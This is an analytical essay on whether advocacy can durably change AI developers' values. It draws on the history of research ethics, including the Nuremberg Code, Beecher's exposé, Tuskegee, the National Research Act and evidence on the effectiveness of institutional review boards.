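# Can advocacy durably change the values of AI developers? Evidence from the history of professional ethics

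## What would count as advocacy changing a profession's values?

Professional ethics is the set of duties that members of an occupation accept towards clients, employers and the public, beyond what the law asks of everyone. Doctors and engineers have such duties, as do scientists who experiment on people. A professional body usually writes these duties down in a code of ethics. Many of these codes came about partly through advocacy, a deliberate effort from inside or outside the profession to change what its members think they ought to do.

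Advocates have recently turned to AI developers (the researchers, engineers and managers who build AI models), especially those at the companies with the most capable models. Most of these advocates want developers to care more about preventing catastrophes. A smaller group wants them to consider AI welfare, meaning the interests that AI systems would have if things could go well or badly for them for their own sake. These efforts are so new that it is hard to tell from AI alone whether they will work or last, but advocates have been trying to change values in medicine and engineering for much longer.

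A good deal of money depends on the answer. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for the year totals roughly $1.85 billion, with some double counting. Much of that pays for technical research, which has little to do with persuasion, but fieldbuilding largely means convincing people that the problem is worth devoting their careers to.

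Some advocacy is aimed directly at developers. In *What should you do next?*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours tells employees of frontier AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and offers three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees objected to the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in reply. The other two are people who left the company. One now works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the other founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote its *AI 2027* report. Whether any of the three changed the values of AI developers depends on what counts as such a change.

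### Four levels of success

At the level of adoption, a statement exists but nothing else need have happened. Suppose an infection-control nurse drafts a hand-washing pledge for a hospital, the director signs it, and then every doctor and nurse on the surgical ward signs too. A historian working from documents would record a success, even if the staff signed because the director was standing there and in private still find the fuss about hands insulting.

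Now suppose the nurse is persuasive. In a survey a year later, the staff write that clean hands matter a great deal and that they nearly always wash. Their attitudes have changed, as far as a survey can detect, but the ward uses exactly as much soap as before. The sinks are at the far end of the corridor, and rounds are short. The staff aren't quite lying, because people remember the times they washed better than the times they didn't.

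Practice changes when people act differently, which can only be known by measuring what they do. Suppose a hospital puts a soap dispenser beside each bed and soap use triples. Later, the nurse who promoted handwashing takes another job, the posters come down, and a third of the staff are off sick one winter, leaving the rest with little time to wash. If they still do, the change is durable, because it has outlasted the campaign and its first supporters and has held when washing became difficult. The last condition is the most important, since almost anyone can keep a principle that requires no sacrifice. For an AI developer, the sacrifice might be a late release or a lost job.

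A campaign can also skip levels, changing behavior without changing values. The hospital could have moved the dispensers and docked the pay of anyone who didn't use them. Staff would then have cleaned their hands while still thinking it was silly, and patients would have been just as well off. The difference still matters to an advocate planning a budget, because that result would be a reason to spend on dispensers and penalties rather than on changing values.

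The levels also differ in how easy they are to observe. Codes, oaths, petitions and surveys record stated values, meaning what practitioners say they believe or would do, and are easy to collect. Observing practice requires inspection or good records, and showing durability requires years of records, including at least one bad year. The historical evidence is therefore probably most plentiful for the levels that matter least to a patient or the public.

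### What makes an occupation a profession

The older cases mostly concern professions, and AI development may not be one. A profession usually has specialised training, a mandatory licence, a code of ethics, discipline by fellow members, and legal liability for work that falls below the profession's own standard. AI development seems to lack much of this, since Sharma (2025), a legal scholar, proposes introducing the full set for AI engineers: accredited degrees, mandatory licences for commercial work, independent bodies that write codes and technical guidelines, penalties up to loss of the licence, and malpractice suits against individual engineers.

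*Professional Licensure Organizational Behavior and the Public Interest* describes the promise that professions traditionally make to the public in exchange for running their own affairs: members will work conscientiously without supervision, and the profession itself will deal with the rare member who does not. To keep this promise, professions have sought exclusive control over licensing, certification and the accreditation of courses.

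AI developers have the training, in the sense that few people could do the work without long study. But no one requires them to take a particular course, and Sharma complains that some people building AI lack the skills for it.

AI developers have no licence. In 2013 NCEES, the national council that runs American engineering licence exams, introduced an exam for software engineers, and 81 candidates took it over five sittings. Only 19 registered for April 2018, and the council dropped the exam after April 2019, though software engineers can still seek a licence through the computer engineering exam. According to IEEE-USA InSight, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. The larger reason for the low turnout is probably that programmers could earn a good living without a licence.

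The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, has a code of ethics and disciplines members who break it. Under its published enforcement procedure, penalties range from a letter of admonishment through suspension and publication bans to expulsion, and at a full hearing three-quarters of the governing council must agree. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in 2021 the council voted unanimously to expel a professor of computer engineering who had corrupted peer review at three or more conferences, and barred him from ACM journals and proceedings until 2036. That is a serious penalty for an academic, but it would hardly affect an engineer at an AI company who never publishes and never joined ACM. ACM cannot stop either of them from building models.

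The standard of liability for AI builders is unsettled. Courts judge most people by what a reasonable person would have done, but they judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their own profession, which allows for a range of competent practice. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that AI builders should not yet be judged this way. For the near term he favours strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it, careless or not. Society does not yet depend on AI work as it depends on medicine, he reasons, so it loses less if liability makes builders hold back. He would bring in the professional standard later, in areas where experts continue to disagree about good practice.

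The laws that bind AI development apply to companies. California, New York and Illinois each require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists penalties in Illinois of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state attorney general enforces them, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. These laws cover individual employees mainly as potential whistleblowers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that California forbids retaliation against risk staff who report a catastrophic danger. The law therefore gives some protection to developers who act on conscience, but it does not punish those who don't by revoking a licence.

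Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, reviewed the histories of eighteen occupations and concluded that licences and certificates are less essential to a profession than people suppose. He considered the core to be autonomous expertise combined with an ideal of service. AI developers have the expertise, and advocates are in effect trying to supply the ideal. Developers' autonomy is doubtful, since their employers decide what to build and when to release it. Looking back on that article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) expected future occupations to mix professional and bureaucratic elements, which describes an AI company fairly well. Some critics go further and argue that AI lacks the features that make medical ethics work.

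### Paper rules and outside pressure

The hospital whose staff signed the pledge and went on as before is a case of decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a rule on paper but its daily work doesn't change. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argues that organisations adopt formal structures partly because they look right to outsiders. A firm with the approved committees and policies gains legitimacy and resources, which improve its chances of survival. To keep those benefits without disrupting its work, the firm lets its daily practice diverge from its formal structures, and this can happen without anyone involved being cynical.

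Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, think this gap between policy and practice gets too much attention. They consider a gap between means and ends more common and more serious. In that case, people follow the rule, but it doesn't produce the result that justified it. For example, everyone on the ward might wash their hands as the rule requires while infections keep spreading through badly sterilised catheters. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to become increasingly complex internally, reform themselves continually, and divert resources from their core goals.

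An Illinois law shows why the two gaps need separate names. From January 2028, it requires every large AI developer there to hire an independent auditor each year. METR reads the statute as requiring the auditor to check whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework. The act does not direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe. A clean audit would therefore be decent evidence against a gap between policy and practice, but not against the other gap.

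Two kinds of outside pressure can make practitioners follow policy. The first comes from gatekeepers, bodies whose approval practitioners need before they can work, such as funders, journals, licensing boards and hospitals. In research on human subjects, the gatekeeper is the institutional review board, a committee that must approve a study before it begins. The second is outside sanctions, which are penalties imposed by other people or institutions, as distinct from a practitioner's own guilt. They usually follow the offence and include losing a grant, losing a job or being sued.

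AI developers face some sanctions but, in the United States, little gatekeeping. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they run a frontier model there, and can fine them $1,000 a day if they don't. This requirement is paperwork and involves no judgement of the model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would create a real gatekeeper by giving the federal government power to stop a release. As for sanctions, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

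Both kinds of pressure make it harder to tell whether a profession's values have changed. If scientists ask their subjects for consent because journals would otherwise reject their papers, advocates may have changed the minds of a few dozen editors and hardly any scientists. That can still be a success for advocacy, and it gives advocates a reason to talk to editors.

### Three ways to misread the record

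Several causes of change in a profession often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate, as Sharma's history of American medicine shows. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, surgeons picked up dropped instruments and carried on, and so many patients sued that a historian she quotes calls it an "unprecedented malpractice epidemic". Doctors then campaigned for licences, medical schools lengthened their courses and set entrance exams, the American Medical Association helped to standardise treatment, and bacteriology entered the curriculum. Sharma credits professionalisation with improving care, and she may be right, but a surgeon who has learned what germs do has a reason to clean his instruments that doesn't depend on a code. Separating such causes requires looking at the order of events, at places where one cause was absent, and at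 what happened when a cause went away.

Something similar is happening in AI. Spending on AI safety has risen steeply in the same two years that three states passed laws and models improved very fast. Coefficient Giving cites rapid progress in capabilities as one reason for its hurry. That progress is therefore prompting advocates to act, and it may well be raising developers' concern directly by showing them what their models can do. Spending and developers' concern could rise together even if the spending achieved nothing.

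The second problem is that historians are more likely to write about successful campaigns than failed ones. If ten of a hundred campaigns to reform professions succeed, and historians write about all ten but only five of the more interesting failures, someone who reads every book on the subject will put the success rate at two in three instead of one in ten. The software engineering licence is the kind of attempt that drops out of the record, because it failed quietly for lack of candidates. Sharma recommends medicine, law and accounting as models, but these are occupations where professionalisation succeeded. The same caution applies to 80,000 Hours, which mentions "dozens" of frontier employees who have used their leverage but doesn't give the number who tried and failed. Studies that count a whole class of cases, such as every hospital in a region or every firm that signed a code, are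 better evidence here than any number of famous cases.

A group's average values can also change through selection, meaning who joins and who leaves. For example, an AI company might have 100 staff, 30 of whom put safety first. If it hires another 100 people, 60 of whom put safety first, the share rises from 30 to 45 per cent without anyone changing their mind. If 20 of the original 30 resign instead, the share falls to 12.5 per cent, and an outsider might conclude that the company had persuaded its staff to stop putting safety first.

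Advocates encourage people both to join frontier AI companies and to leave them. 80,000 Hours recommends some safety roles at these companies, though its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) treats influence over a company's culture as a bonus and a poor main reason to join. Coefficient Giving thinks many people now at these companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and has launched a programme to fund founders. If the most worried employees take up the offer, average concern inside the companies drops while concern in the field as a whole stays the same.

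People also really do change their minds, and they can move away from the views advocates want them to hold. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues may lead a new recruit to take the risks less seriously for social reasons, and that high pay keeps some people in jobs they think they should leave. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is harsher, telling would-be safety researchers that they will "be assimilated". Neither source measures how often this happens. Measuring it would take a study that surveys the same people from year to year, including after they leave. One survey of a company's staff would not be enough, nor would two surveys of whoever works there at the time.

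## Did written research codes stop abusive experiments before the law stepped in?

The history of human-subjects research in the United States is close to a test of whether an ethics code works without enforcement. American judges wrote rules for experiments on people in 1947, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 1974. For most of the years between, researchers risked very little by ignoring the rules, so any effect the rules had must have come mainly through researchers' own values.

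### A code from a war crimes trial

From December 1946 to August 1947 an American court in Nuremberg tried twenty-three defendants, twenty of them physicians, for atrocities in the name of medical science. The judges sentenced seven to death. They also set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, which became known as the Nuremberg Code.

The first principle of the Nuremberg Code calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Subjects must be legally able to consent, and free from force, fraud and pressure. To make an informed decision, they must also know what the experiment is for, how long it will last, what researchers will do to them and what harm might result. Everyone who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment has a personal duty to make sure these conditions are met. Taken literally, the principle rules out research on small children and unconscious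 patients, because they cannot consent.

The *ACHRE Report* (1995), from President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, traces much of the Nuremberg Code's wording to Andrew Ivy, a medical researcher whom the American Medical Association (AMA) had lent to the prosecution. Ivy wrote a list of rules, beginning with consent, and gave it to both the prosecution and the AMA. On 11 December 1946, two days after the trial opened, the AMA approved a short version as policy. About 70 per cent of American doctors belonged to the association and received its journal, but the journal printed the rules in small type among other meeting business.

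Ivy testified that American doctors already followed the rules. Under cross-examination he conceded that nobody in America had printed them before that December, and said that doctors had understood them "only as a matter of common practice". The AMA's own history counts against this claim, because its members had rejected a 1916 proposal to require consent in research, as Oliva, Chekan and Barr report in *Beecher’s Bombshell and the Complicated History of Informed Consent* (2022).

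If Ivy was right, the Code had nothing to change in America, and most American researchers seem to have agreed. The physician Jay Katz summed up their attitude as "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians". *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics* (Moreno 1997) gives several reasons for it. To these researchers, the Nazi doctors' crimes looked too extreme to be relevant to civilised scientists, and a concentration camp looked nothing like a hospital. Doctors considered the Hippocratic tradition a good enough guide. The consent rule also couldn't apply to children, and doctors were already doing research on children that they thought important.

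Katz thought this was a misreading. In *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996), he argued that the judges meant the Code to cover ordinary hospital research. A few researchers had taken the same view decades earlier. The sociologist Renée Fox, who studied a metabolic research ward in the early 1950s, found that its doctors worried a good deal about the ethics of their experiments and used a paraphrase of the Code as their working principle.

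### Rules that few researchers saw

Government officials took consent more seriously than doctors did, at least on paper. During and just after World War II, researchers on the atomic bomb project injected hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was for. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the project's work in 1947 and kept the injections secret, apparently for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Its general manager also wrote two letters setting rules for future experiments. The second required "informed consent in writing" before researchers gave patients anything known or suspected to be harmful.

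The Advisory Committee found no evidence that the agency wrote these rules into research contracts or routinely told contractors about them. In 1951 an information officer at the agency's own Los Alamos laboratory wrote to ask what the policy was.

The Defense Department adopted the Nuremberg Code. According to Moreno, who worked on the Advisory Committee's staff, the department's medical advisers had argued since 1950 about experiments on volunteers, including prisoners. In October 1952 a department lawyer, Stephen Jackson, advised them to adopt the Nuremberg principles in full because they already had international legal standing. Anna Rosenberg, an assistant secretary, also wanted consent to be in writing. Charles Wilson, the new Secretary of Defense, signed the policy on 26 February 1953.

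The Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953) repeated the Code's consent rule, required a signature before a witness, and forbade all experiments on prisoners of war. It covered research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. It was Top Secret and stayed classified until August 1975. A secret rule can do little to change a profession's values because most members of the profession don't know it exists.

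The Army did issue an unclassified version in June 1953. In 1954 its surgeon general extended the principles to all research with "human volunteers", but sent them to outside contractors as a "nonmandatory guide".

### What researchers did with their patients

The Advisory Committee had better evidence on this question than any earlier inquiry. According to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, it had access to government papers, including those still secret, and reviewed hundreds of thousands of them. It heard more than 200 witnesses. Through an Ethics Oral History Project, it also asked eminent physicians how they and their colleagues had conducted research in the 1940s and 1950s.

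The Committee concluded that between 1944 and 1974 doctors commonly used patients as research subjects without the patients' awareness or consent, but its evidence has gaps. It identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments from those years and found only fragmentary records for most of them. The interviews relied on memories some forty years old. Still, a retired doctor with a reputation to protect is more likely to falsely remember asking for consent than to falsely remember not asking, so the interviews probably understate how often doctors failed to ask.

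Healthy volunteers fared better than sick patients. Researchers who worked with healthy volunteers had a tradition of consent going back at least to Walter Reed's experiments around 1900, and the Navy had required "informed volunteers" since 1932. These practices predate the Code, so it can't have created them. Doctors treating sick people followed a different tradition, in which patients trusted the physician to know best. The Code's consent requirement was new there, but it seems to have had little effect.

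An experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital shows how little written codes did to stop abuse. From 1953 to 1957, doctors there injected uranium into eleven dying patients, nearly all with brain cancer. The doctors wanted to see whether uranium would collect in tumours, and a government laboratory wanted data for worker safety standards. No patient could expect to benefit, and at least three had kidney damage when they died. One investigator testified in 1995 that he used to tell patients everything the doctors knew, and the Advisory Committee had no other evidence about what the patients were told. But at least one patient can't have consented, since he had arrived unconscious after an injury and the hospital never learned his name.

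Besides issuing its letters on consent, the Atomic Energy Commission required any institution that wanted radioactive isotopes for use in people to set up a committee of at least three qualified doctors or researchers to review the physical risks. The agency supplied the isotopes, so it could refuse institutions that didn't comply. The Advisory Committee found that institutions widely followed this rule, though it could not establish that every one always did. The agency did not back its consent letters in this way, and didn't even mention them in the written material it sent to isotope users.

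Part of the explanation is probably that doctors already cared about harming patients, so a rule about risk didn't have to change their behavior as much. But doctors presumably cared just as much about harm from external radiation, and the Committee found no evidence of a parallel review for those experiments. The agency's control over access to isotopes probably accounts for much of the difference.

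### The profession writes its own version

The World Medical Association, an international body representing doctors, began discussing a research code in 1954 and adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The Declaration was more flexible than the Nuremberg Code about consent when an experiment might also benefit the patient. Doctors were then to obtain consent if they could and if the patient's psychology allowed it. The profession narrowed the gap between code and practice by moving the code towards what doctors were already doing.

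Harvard Medical School did much the same on a smaller scale. In 1961 its administrators noticed a clause in the Army's research contracts that essentially restated the Nuremberg Code. This might have given the Code force, since a contractor who violated the clause could lose the contract. An assistant dean objected that the judges had written the Code in response to Nazi atrocities and that it didn't necessarily suit American research. Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor of anaesthesiology, agreed to draft an alternative. It relied less on consent and more on the relationship between doctor and patient, and Moreno reports that the Army let Harvard use it instead.

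Four years later, Beecher became American medicine's best-known critic of unethical research. In March 1965, at a meeting that a drug company had arranged for science journalists, he described 18 published experiments that he considered unethical. Two colleagues called a press conference the next day and accused him of "gross and irresponsible exaggeration". The AMA's journal rejected his written version, but the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in June 1966, overruling six of his seven reviewers.

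The article describes 22 experiments, including ones in which researchers withheld penicillin from soldiers with rheumatic fever, transplanted a melanoma from one patient into another, and deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis. Beecher left out the researchers' names and the references, though many readers could recognise the studies. He alerted the major newspapers before publication. Oliva and colleagues note that he included none of his own experiments, though his 1956 paper on the effects of LSD on students didn't mention consent.

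The public was shocked, and doctors outside the universities mostly supported Beecher, but researchers attacked him. According to Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991), the more common complaint was that he had judged the 1950s by later standards, and that nobody at the time had considered consent necessary. Yet the AMA, the researchers' own association, had made consent its policy in 1946. Researchers who sincerely remembered the 1950s as a time before standards were presumably unaware of that policy.

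Beecher didn't want the law to step in. *Beecher's Bombshell*, published by PRIM&R, a nonprofit that educates research administrators, summarises the historian Laura Stark's view that he hoped to reform researchers' priorities and leave decisions to professional judgement. Regulation came anyway, although his article didn't start it.

### A funder makes a rule

On 8 February 1966, the US Surgeon General wrote to every institution with a research grant from the Public Health Service, the federal agency that included the National Institutes of Health. To receive money for research on people, an institution now needed a committee of local colleagues to review whether each proposal protected its subjects. The policy also required consent. Oliva and colleagues present this rule as a response to the discontent that followed Beecher's article, but the letter cited by the Advisory Committee is dated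 four months before the article appeared, so the article can't have caused the rule. Beecher's 1965 talk may have contributed.

Officials also had more pressing reasons. In 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher, and a colleague arranged for elderly patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn to be injected with live cancer cells. Some of the patients were too ill to consent or spoke no English, and nobody told the others that the cells were cancerous. Newspapers reported the experiment in early 1964. The Public Health Service had helped pay for the work, and a lawsuit against the hospital led the agency's lawyers to ask what the agency might be responsible for. In June 1965 Senator Jacob Javits wrote to the Surgeon General, concerned that the consent rules Congress had passed for drug trials in 1962 didn't cover other research.

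Southam's later career is good evidence of what his colleagues valued. After New York State authorities held a disciplinary hearing against him, the American Association for Cancer Research elected him vice president in 1967, and he became its president a year later.

### Tuskegee

The government itself committed the worst abuse of the period. In 1932 the Public Health Service began following about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, some 400 of whom had syphilis, to observe how the disease progressed untreated. The men believed they were getting treatment. When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the doctors withheld it.

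The Tuskegee syphilis study continued for twenty-five years after the Nuremberg Code was issued. It also continued after the Public Health Service, which ran it, adopted its own policies on research ethics. In 1966 the agency began to demand ethical review from the universities it funded. That same year Peter Buxtun, who interviewed venereal disease patients for the agency in San Francisco, complained to his superiors about the study and compared it to the experiments of Nazi doctors. In October 1967 the agency extended similar requirements to its own research. In 1969, after Buxtun complained again, an official panel considered the study and let it continue.

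Buxtun complained inside the agency for six years, and although its written policy supported him, his complaints did not stop the study. He then took the story to the press. Jean Heller of the Associated Press published it on 25 July 1972, and the study was over by the end of the year.

Congress held hearings, and in 1973 senators proposed several remedies. Hubert Humphrey wanted a federal board to regulate human experiments as the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates the stock market. Congress passed a milder law, the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking grants for research on people to have a review board and created a temporary commission to work out ethical principles. The final text passed the Senate by 72 votes to 14 and the House by 311 to 10, according to The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*. President Nixon signed it on 12 July 1974.

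In a comment on that essay, the lawyer Alexander Capron points out that the Act applied only to research that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare conducted or supported. Other agencies kept their own rules. The CIA, which had tested drugs on unwitting people, formally adopted consent requirements only in 1976, after an executive order.

### Did the codes fail?

Written codes largely failed to stop abusive experiments before the law stepped in. For nearly two decades after Nuremberg, American doctors commonly experimented on patients without their consent, although their professional association and several federal agencies had consent rules. This gap between policy and practice was unusual because many researchers had never seen the policies. The changes in 1966 and 1974 followed lawsuits, press reports and pressure from Congress, and they worked by attaching conditions to grant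 money.

The codes may have led to a small improvement that went unnoticed, because nobody measured how often researchers asked patients for consent in 1946 or in 1960. Beecher's 22 cases don't show how common abuse was, because he chose them arbitrarily. Rules tied to funding didn't prevent every abuse either, since the Public Health Service could impose conditions on universities while its own doctors kept observing untreated men in Alabama.

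Defenders of the codes can reply that a scandal requires a standard that someone has broken, and that the codes supplied one. The Belmont Report (*Ethical Principles and Guidelines*, 1978), written by the commission that Congress created, called the Nuremberg Code the prototype of later codes. American courts began to cite the Code in 1973. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to let a soldier sue the Army for secretly giving him LSD, and four justices invoked the Code in dissent. The Advisory Committee also judged the old experiments partly by the policies and professional rules of the time, which it could do only because people had written them down.

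This defence is weaker for the scandals themselves. Beecher, who did the most to expose his colleagues, criticised the Code's "naive assumption" that researchers could easily obtain consent. Buxtun did cite the Nazi doctors, but his superiors were unmoved. Newspaper readers in 1972 hardly needed a code to be appalled that government doctors had left syphilis untreated for forty years.

Moreno makes a subtler case for the Code, arguing that its consent principle spread in stages, first to prisoners, then to healthy volunteers, then to patients who couldn't benefit from an experiment, and last to patients who might. He attributes this to "a growth in moral perception". But the later stages also coincided with the thalidomide disaster, the Brooklyn lawsuit and the new conditions on grants, and his history doesn't separate their effects from those of a change in what doctors believed.

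His account of the Pentagon is better evidence that a written code matters. The department's medical advisers had failed for more than two years to settle their own policy. Jackson could end the argument because he could borrow the Code, a complete text with legal authority. The Army borrowed it again for the contracts that Harvard resisted, and the drafters of later federal rules could build on it. The Code seems to have been most useful to officials who already had the power to impose rules and needed to decide what they should be.

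## What have compulsory ethics boards achieved?

Institutional review boards (IRBs) have had half a century, since the National Research Act of 1974, to change what American researchers do and perhaps what they believe.

### How a board works

A board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. Most members of university and hospital boards are volunteers with other jobs.

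Before enrolling anyone, a researcher sends the board the study's full plan, called a protocol, along with the consent form and related documents. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that the next steps depend on the risk. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life or a routine medical examination, one experienced member can often approve the study alone. Riskier studies go to a meeting that a majority of members, including a non-scientist, must attend.

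Board members consider whether the researcher has kept the risks as low as possible, whether subjects will know enough to decide whether to take part, and whether the researcher is choosing them fairly. They can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it. University officials can block a study the board has approved but cannot overrule a refusal. After approval, the board reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can suspend them.

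Two federal agencies enforce ethics board review. An institution that wants money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for research on people must file a written assurance that it will follow the rules. The department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) can suspend that assurance, which immediately stops all HHS-funded research on people at the institution. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires board review for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, and can disqualify a board that breaks its rules. Research outside both systems, such as a privately funded trial of a new surgical technique, may not require board review under federal law. Separate committees oversee research on animals.

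### From principles to regulations

The government published the Belmont Report in April 1979. It sets out three principles:

- **Respect for persons:** people make their own choices, and those less able to do so get extra protection.
- **Beneficence:** researchers protect subjects from harm, and make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as they can.
- **Justice:** the burdens and benefits of research fall fairly, so researchers don't choose people merely because they are easy to find or to manipulate.

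The Belmont Report ties each principle to a procedure. Respect requires informed consent, beneficence requires an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice requires fair selection of subjects. These procedures made the report much easier to turn into regulations than a general appeal to conscience would have been.

Those regulations are the Common Rule, which fifteen federal agencies adopted in 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), it governs federally supported research and rests on the Belmont principles. Officials published a large revision in 2017, usually called the 2018 revision, and most of it took effect in January 2019. The revision exempted more kinds of low-risk research, ended yearly reviews for many low-risk studies, and required consent forms to begin with the key facts.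 Since 2020, most federally funded studies with several American sites have had to use a single board.

### The shutdowns of 1998 to 2001

Boards came under much closer scrutiny in the late 1990s. SACHRP (2023), the committee that advised HHS on research subjects, traces this to congressional hearings in 1997, after which federal officials suspended or otherwise penalised several boards. In June 1998 the HHS inspector general issued four reports on the system. The main one, *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform*, warned that boards had too much to review and too little time and expertise to do it.

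In May 1999 federal officials suspended research on people at Duke University Medical Center for a few days, mainly over how its ethics board operated. That September Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after similar treatment. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins, died after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma study. Papers from the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage, but neither the researcher nor the ethics board had found them. In July the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Hopkins's medical institutions, then let it begin to resume within days.

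Boards had approved both of the fatal studies, but the response was to strengthen the boards and the bureaucracy around them. HHS had created OHRP in June 2000 to replace an office inside the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research that the office policed. According to SACHRP, research organisations outside government set up an accreditation scheme, a certificate for board staff and a training programme for investigators. In *Regulating Human Research* (2020), the sociologist Sarah Babb describes how universities moved much of the work from volunteer professors to professional compliance administrators.

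That was a sensible reaction to the threat. A suspension could stop thousands of studies over the failings of one committee, so universities protected themselves against what inspectors were likely to find, which is mostly problems with paperwork. In the FDA's formal letters to boards it inspected between 2010 and 2021, the most common complaints were poor minutes and missing written procedures. Officials and experts told GAO that accreditors also concentrate on policies and documents, and don't audit a board's decisions or talk to research subjects.

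### What inspectors and scholars have measured

In April 2021 the United States had 2,303 active boards reviewing research under HHS or FDA rules, and 56 per cent of them were at universities. Many boards answer to both agencies, which inspect them very differently. GAO's figures cover fiscal years 2010 to 2021.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Boards overseen (April 2021) | 1,481 | 2,149 |
| Average inspections a year | about 133 | about 7 |
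| Routine inspections over 12 years | 1,469 | 29 |
| Studies examined per inspection | up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
| Result | 4% of all inspections led to official action | 52% of routine inspections found the board breaking rules |

The two results are not directly comparable, because FDA's figure leaves out problems it considered too minor for official action. Still, OHRP sent teams of eight to ten people who read far more files than FDA did, and they found violations at about half the places they visited without a prior complaint. FDA's low figure is therefore weak evidence that boards follow the rules.

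Commercial boards have taken over much of the work. These independent boards, which have no tie to the institutions doing the research, reviewed 25 per cent of the drug research in FDA's data in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the later figure by slowing research at universities. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to approval, compared with about eighteen weeks at two boards attached to institutions. Some policymakers worry that boards with a profit motive will favour volume over care. FDA took official action after 7 per cent of its inspections of independent boards, somewhat above the rate for all boards.

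None of these numbers measure whether boards protect anyone. GAO found that neither agency had ever assessed this, although the inspector general had urged officials in 1998 to develop performance measures. The closest thing to a direct test was an undercover operation by GAO. In 2009 it reported that it had approached three independent boards with a study of a medical device that did not exist, and one had approved it. That board later closed. Three boards is a tiny sample, but the operation shows that such tests are possible.

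Academic research has the same gap. GAO cites four reviews that found no validated measure of how well boards protect subjects, including Abbott and Grady's systematic review of studies of boards (2011). *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, by Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), had a broader scope and found 198 studies of ethics review. None used a controlled trial, and only two were longitudinal. Three-quarters examined administrative processes, while seven involved people who had taken part in research. Scholars have also built questionnaires and checklists for rating boards, but a high rating is only indirect evidence of protection. Abdirisak reports analysing ten of these tools with colleagues in *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight*.

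HHS agreed with GAO that it should look for better measures. It held public meetings and consulted its advisory committee, which called the existing standards "proxies for quality and effectiveness" and asked for research grants to develop others. By December 2025 GAO had marked the recommendation as implemented, though it noted that HHS had adopted no new approach. This is an example of the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe. Boards meet, institutions file assurances and inspectors check minutes, but nobody knows how much harm this prevents.

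### The case against the boards

Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that ethics boards do more harm than good. In his view, researchers seldom seriously harm their subjects, while review delays or discourages research that would help many more people. Boards also have lopsided incentives, because a subject's death in an approved study may put them in the newspapers, while patients who die because a treatment arrived late can't be identified.

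Ethics review could cause many deaths when it delays a study that would otherwise go ahead. If a new treatment will save 1,200 lives a year and review delays it by three months, 300 people die waiting. But if the trial is also waiting those three months for funding, review adds no delay.

The evidence on delay is slightly better than the evidence on protection. A RAND study of 263 boards, which GAO cites, found that full reviews averaged about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university boards. Silberman and Kahn's *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (2011) concluded that review burdens research, but that the evidence was too thin to say how much. The burden was clear only for research at several sites, where separate local boards sometimes demanded different and even competing changes to identical protocols. The rule requiring a single board for such research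 is a response to that complaint.

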